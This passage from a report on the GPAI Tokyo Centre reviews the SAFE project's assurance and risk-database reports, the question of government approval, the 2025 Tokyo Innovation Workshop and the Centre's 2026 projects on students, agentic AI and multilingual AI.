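Martinez's two tracks produced a joint report, *Technical Trustworthiness and Data Governance Assurance of Models* (Cortés, Yoshinaga and colleagues, 2025), which reviews how developers and national AI safety institutes check models. The methods include studying a model's internal workings, auditing its training data, measuring its accuracy, diagnosing its failures and attacking it to find weaknesses.

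The main problem Cortés and colleagues found was that the British and American institutes could test a model before its release only if the developer agreed. In 2024 the two institutes jointly tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They examined biological, cyber and software development abilities in both models, but checked the safeguards only on Claude. Cortés and colleagues pointed out that the institutes did not explain the difference.

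Outsiders also cannot easily judge what a successful test means. Developers choose their own methods, which nobody certifies, and some institutes keep their methods secret so that companies cannot prepare for the tests.

The paper raised the concern that companies would eventually cooperate only where the law required it. The EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and impose penalties, while the American institute can offer only voluntary guidance. Japan also relies largely on guidance, but the paper argued that Japanese companies tend to follow it because they are used to heeding regulators and fear for their reputations. It suggested that Japan might make its guidelines legally binding if companies, especially foreign ones, ignored them.

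The paper calls for data audits that go beyond privacy law and show where training data came from, whether anyone has altered it and whether it is true. It also says that most databases of AI failures lack enough detail about the system that failed. A useful report, according to the paper, would show whether the fault lay with a person, the data, the model, the software or the hardware.

The report has eight recommendations, although its foreword mentions ten:

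- Treat AI safety and fairness as one agenda, including effects on human rights.
- Strengthen the international network of safety institutes so that it can survive political changes in its member countries.
- Make safety the basis for society's future use of AI.
- Protect human creativity as a human right.
- Enforce rules on social media more strictly to prevent radicalisation.
- Monitor agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence, and challenge companies to stop developing it.
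- Record AI failures as engineers do for other critical systems, including the average time between failures and the part played by human error.
- Work towards standards.

The recommendation on recording failures is the easiest to act on, because engineers in aviation and nuclear power already have methods that AI companies could adapt. Several others are too general to guide a government. The one on standards, for example, does not specify which standards are missing or who should write them.

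In September 2025 the authors added an addendum about newer problems, such as a shortage of good training data and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when an AI agent causes harm. They proposed continuing SAFE as research outside GPAI's formal projects. The Tokyo Centre had already planned a new project on generative AI for 2025.

### The database of risks and safeguards

Hodes's track produced the database. *Mapping the Global AI Safety Risks and Solutions Landscape* (Hodes and Corruble, 2025) explained that existing databases mostly listed risks, while the new one would also link each risk to ways of reducing it. Officials could then see which risks lacked a good safeguard and might need research money or new rules.

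The team began by reading academic papers, industry reports and existing collections, such as the AI Safety Atlas, a textbook on AI risks. They arranged the risks in a hierarchy, from broad categories to specific problems, and wrote articles using standard templates. After several stages of review, they tagged each article by type of harm, type of AI and whether the issue arises before or after release. The database had about 80 articles in March 2025, covering risks, established solutions and solutions still under development.

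*AI safety solutions mapping*, an article on the OECD's AI website, lists "loss of control", the risk that people could lose control of an advanced AI system, as one of eight main risk areas in the database. An official worried about this risk would open an article containing a definition, the main causes and links to solutions, including monitoring a system continuously for abnormal behaviour and automatically isolating it if it behaves worryingly. The article on each solution would explain how it works, which tools exist and what its limitations are.

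The official would still need help choosing between the two. Hodes and Corruble wrote that the database mainly catalogues solutions and does not fully evaluate them, and they advised consulting experts before adopting one. SAFE therefore only partly completed its second step, assessing how well solutions work.

If the database lists no solution for a risk, there may be no known solution, or the team may not have written about it yet. The second explanation is often plausible, since the database has about 80 articles on a very large field. Hodes and Corruble acknowledged that the collection was not exhaustive, but also suggested that officials treat areas with few solutions as likely priorities for research.

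The published report looks unfinished in places. It has a placeholder where the database's web address should be. The summary lists organisations and researchers among the database's contents, but a later chapter describes information about them as a future addition.

The Tokyo Centre paid for the mapping with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, and the Mohammed Bin Rashid School of Government in Dubai. The Dubai school ran the project, and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) in France led the research. Apart Research also contributed, as did the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, although China was not a GPAI member.

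The Dubai school has since expanded the mapping under the name GRASP (Global Risk and AI Safety Preparedness). Its organisers offered it to GPAI and the Tokyo Centre and hoped to include it in the OECD's online catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. Hodes and Corruble wrote that the schedule for updates would depend on funding, which is a significant weakness because a list of AI safeguards goes out of date quickly.

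SAFE's third step, "deploy", only meant presenting solutions to members and partners, which the centre and the experts did at a side event of the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It is hard to tell whether anyone adopted the solutions. Hodes and Corruble described how officials, researchers and companies could use the database, but gave no example of anyone doing so.

As an example of GPAI influencing policy, Cortés and colleagues credited its proposal on detecting AI-generated content with additions to the EU's AI Act. GPAI's experts published their main report on the proposal in 2023, before the Tokyo Centre existed.

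### Did governments approve the reports?

Both SAFE reports begin with a notice that GPAI planned them before its merger with the OECD's AI work, so GPAI and OECD members did not approve them, and readers should not assume that they reflect the members' positions.

The Tokyo Centre described SAFE as more official. In an account of the project written before publication, it said that the merger had put SAFE directly under the OECD and that the reports and database were going through "the necessary approval processes within the OECD and GPAI". On 3 September 2025, the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Publication of the SAFE Project Report* (2025) announced that both reports were on the OECD's website and again called SAFE "a direct OECD project".

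These statements may all be accurate, because approving a project is different from approving its results. GPAI's members included SAFE in their 2024 work plan, but this did not commit them to the experts' conclusions. The approval under way in 2025 may have been only permission to publish. The reports' acknowledgements support this reading, as they record that the SAFE project agreed to "declassify" the reports and make them public.

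The OECD published the reports, but they are best understood as their authors' views. GPAI's governments did not endorse the recommendation to challenge companies to stop developing agentic AI.

### The Tokyo Innovation Workshop

On 28 and 29 May 2025 the centre hosted GPAI's third Innovation Workshop, after those in Montréal and Paris. According to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *GPAI Associated Project Updates*, 137 people from 36 countries attended in person, and with online participants the total was over 170 people from 41 countries. Attendees included officials from many Southeast Asian countries, as well as researchers, companies and civil society groups.

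The organisers chose four themes after surveying experts and others in advance, as the ITU Association of Japan reported:

- the use of AI in developing countries and support for their AI industries and research
- compatibility between different countries' rules and guidelines on AI
- AI for many languages and cultures
- open-source AI, which other people can inspect, reuse and adapt

Participants split into twelve groups on the first day, and groups with the same theme merged on the second. They ended with five project proposals, compared with 44 in Montréal, and the smaller number probably made follow-up easier.

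| Proposal | Problem | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A consortium for multicultural AI | Widely used AI systems reflect few of the world's cultures, and developers may overlook languages with little data | A new project in 2026 |
| An "AI living lab" | Access to AI skills and good practice is unequal | A new project in 2026 |
| A governance framework for open-source AI | Small national organisations lack resources, and few widely used tools exist for making open models safe | Plans for joint guidance |
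| A detailed map of AI governance frameworks | People who follow one framework do not know what else they must do to meet another | Plans for comparing frameworks |
| Voluntary tools for exchanging data | Legal requirements for data differ between countries | No direct successor named |

The first two proposals are the easiest to trace. In November 2025 the centre presented GPAI's members with the consortium and a plan to strengthen AI in emerging countries, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). The three centres then launched two projects for 2026 that build on the workshop, as described in *About the Centres of the GPAI Expert Community*. One will develop datasets and AI models that take account of different cultures. The other, called "Living labs for impact", will be an online platform where people collect, test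 and share good practices in fields such as health, education and energy.

*Advancing human-centric AI* (2025), an article on the OECD's AI website about the workshop, includes the plans for open-source guidance and for comparing frameworks. Neither plan is among the seven projects the centres describe for 2026, although they say they are supporting nine. Two of the seven, both on data sharing, resemble the fifth proposal, but the centres do not link them to the Tokyo workshop.

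All of these are "GPAI-associated" projects, outside the official programme. Member governments can suggest such projects, supply examples or test the resulting tools, according to *The Network of Centres of the GPAI Expert Community's Innovation Workshop*. If governments do so, the centres can find users early.

Of the 76 participants who answered a survey about the workshop, over 90% were satisfied with the discussions and with the results, though a quarter thought the organisers had left out an important theme. Asked about the workshop's main benefit, 36% chose meeting experts they did not know, and 15% chose building consensus before GPAI and OECD meetings. The survey took place too early to measure whether the proposals were useful.

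Almost half of the respondents wanted future workshops in different cities around the world, and a quarter wanted to keep rotating between the three centres. The next workshop took place in Rio de Janeiro on 19 and 20 May 2026. It built on the Tokyo discussions, and its themes included cooperation on AI governance and using different cultures' knowledge to train AI, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Results of the Rio de Janeiro Innovation Workshop* (2026). Harayama helped run the group on cultural diversity. Small teams were to develop the proposals further, and GPAI's members were due to discuss the 2027 projects at their December 2026 meeting.

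### The projects in 2026

The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Projects* lists three ongoing projects, on student communities, agentic AI, and multilingual and multicultural AI. "Living labs for impact" is not on the list, so another centre may be leading it.

The student project grew out of the Future of Work survey that Japanese students first carried out in 2021. Harayama and Arisa Ema led the original team. Students still conduct the interviews and publish their findings each year, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *What is the Student Communities Project?*. Their research is now part of a joint programme with the Montréal and Paris centres, which run their own student activities.

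On 18 February 2026 the three centres and the Commonwealth Educational Media Centre for Asia held a student workshop in New Delhi during India's AI summit. The GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Results of the Mini-Innovation Workshop with Student Participation from 7 Countries* (2026) describes the workshop as an official side event. Khalid, Mehta and Shadrach (2026), in *Empowering Youth in Global AI Governance*, counted 62 students from 20 universities. The students worked in five groups to identify problems with AI, choose the most important ones and develop proposals. Their concerns included poor understanding of AI, its environmental costs and its weak coverage of some languages and cultures.

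Of the 55 people who answered a survey afterwards, 98% said the programme had improved their understanding of AI's effects on society and how to govern it. This is a good result for an educational event, but the organisers also wanted to influence policy. Khalid and colleagues reported that the heads of the participating institutions promised to take the students' ideas to GPAI's ministerial Council. The Council met in New Delhi two days later, but Khalid and colleagues did not record whether ministers discussed the ideas.

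The agentic AI project has a more direct route to governments because it is part of GPAI's official programme and the centre is working on it with the OECD secretariat. It compares existing definitions of agentic AI and collects examples of how organisations use it. This work is much milder than the recommendation in the SAFE report, even though Merve Hickok, who co-wrote that report, is advising the centre on the new project.

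Harayama and Hickok presented their plans for collecting examples in November 2025, and other experts asked them to cover more countries and subjects. By June 2026 the centre had interviewed companies and other organisations in various countries. NICT reported that Harayama presented the analysis to GPAI's members in Paris and that Hickok presented the research to the expert community. NICT did not name the organisations or describe the findings in its report on the meeting.

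The project on multilingual and multicultural AI best suits the centre's host, because NICT has worked on machine translation for many years. In March 2026 NICT researchers presented their work on speech translation and multilingual AI to Southeast Asian officials and experts at a workshop in Bangkok. The workshop was on the OECD's AI Policy Toolkit, which the Japanese and British governments supported, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on Participation in the Second Co-creation Workshop* (2026). The centre's staff introduced GPAI and invited participants to its later events.

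The centre followed this with an expert meeting on multilingual and multicultural generative AI at NICT's Tokyo offices on 30 October 2026. The latest news on the home page of *Asia Multilingual & Multicultural AI Workshop* (GPAI Tokyo Centre, 2026) is from two days before the meeting and contains no results. The wider project's success will depend on whether it produces the datasets and models it promised and whether developers use them.
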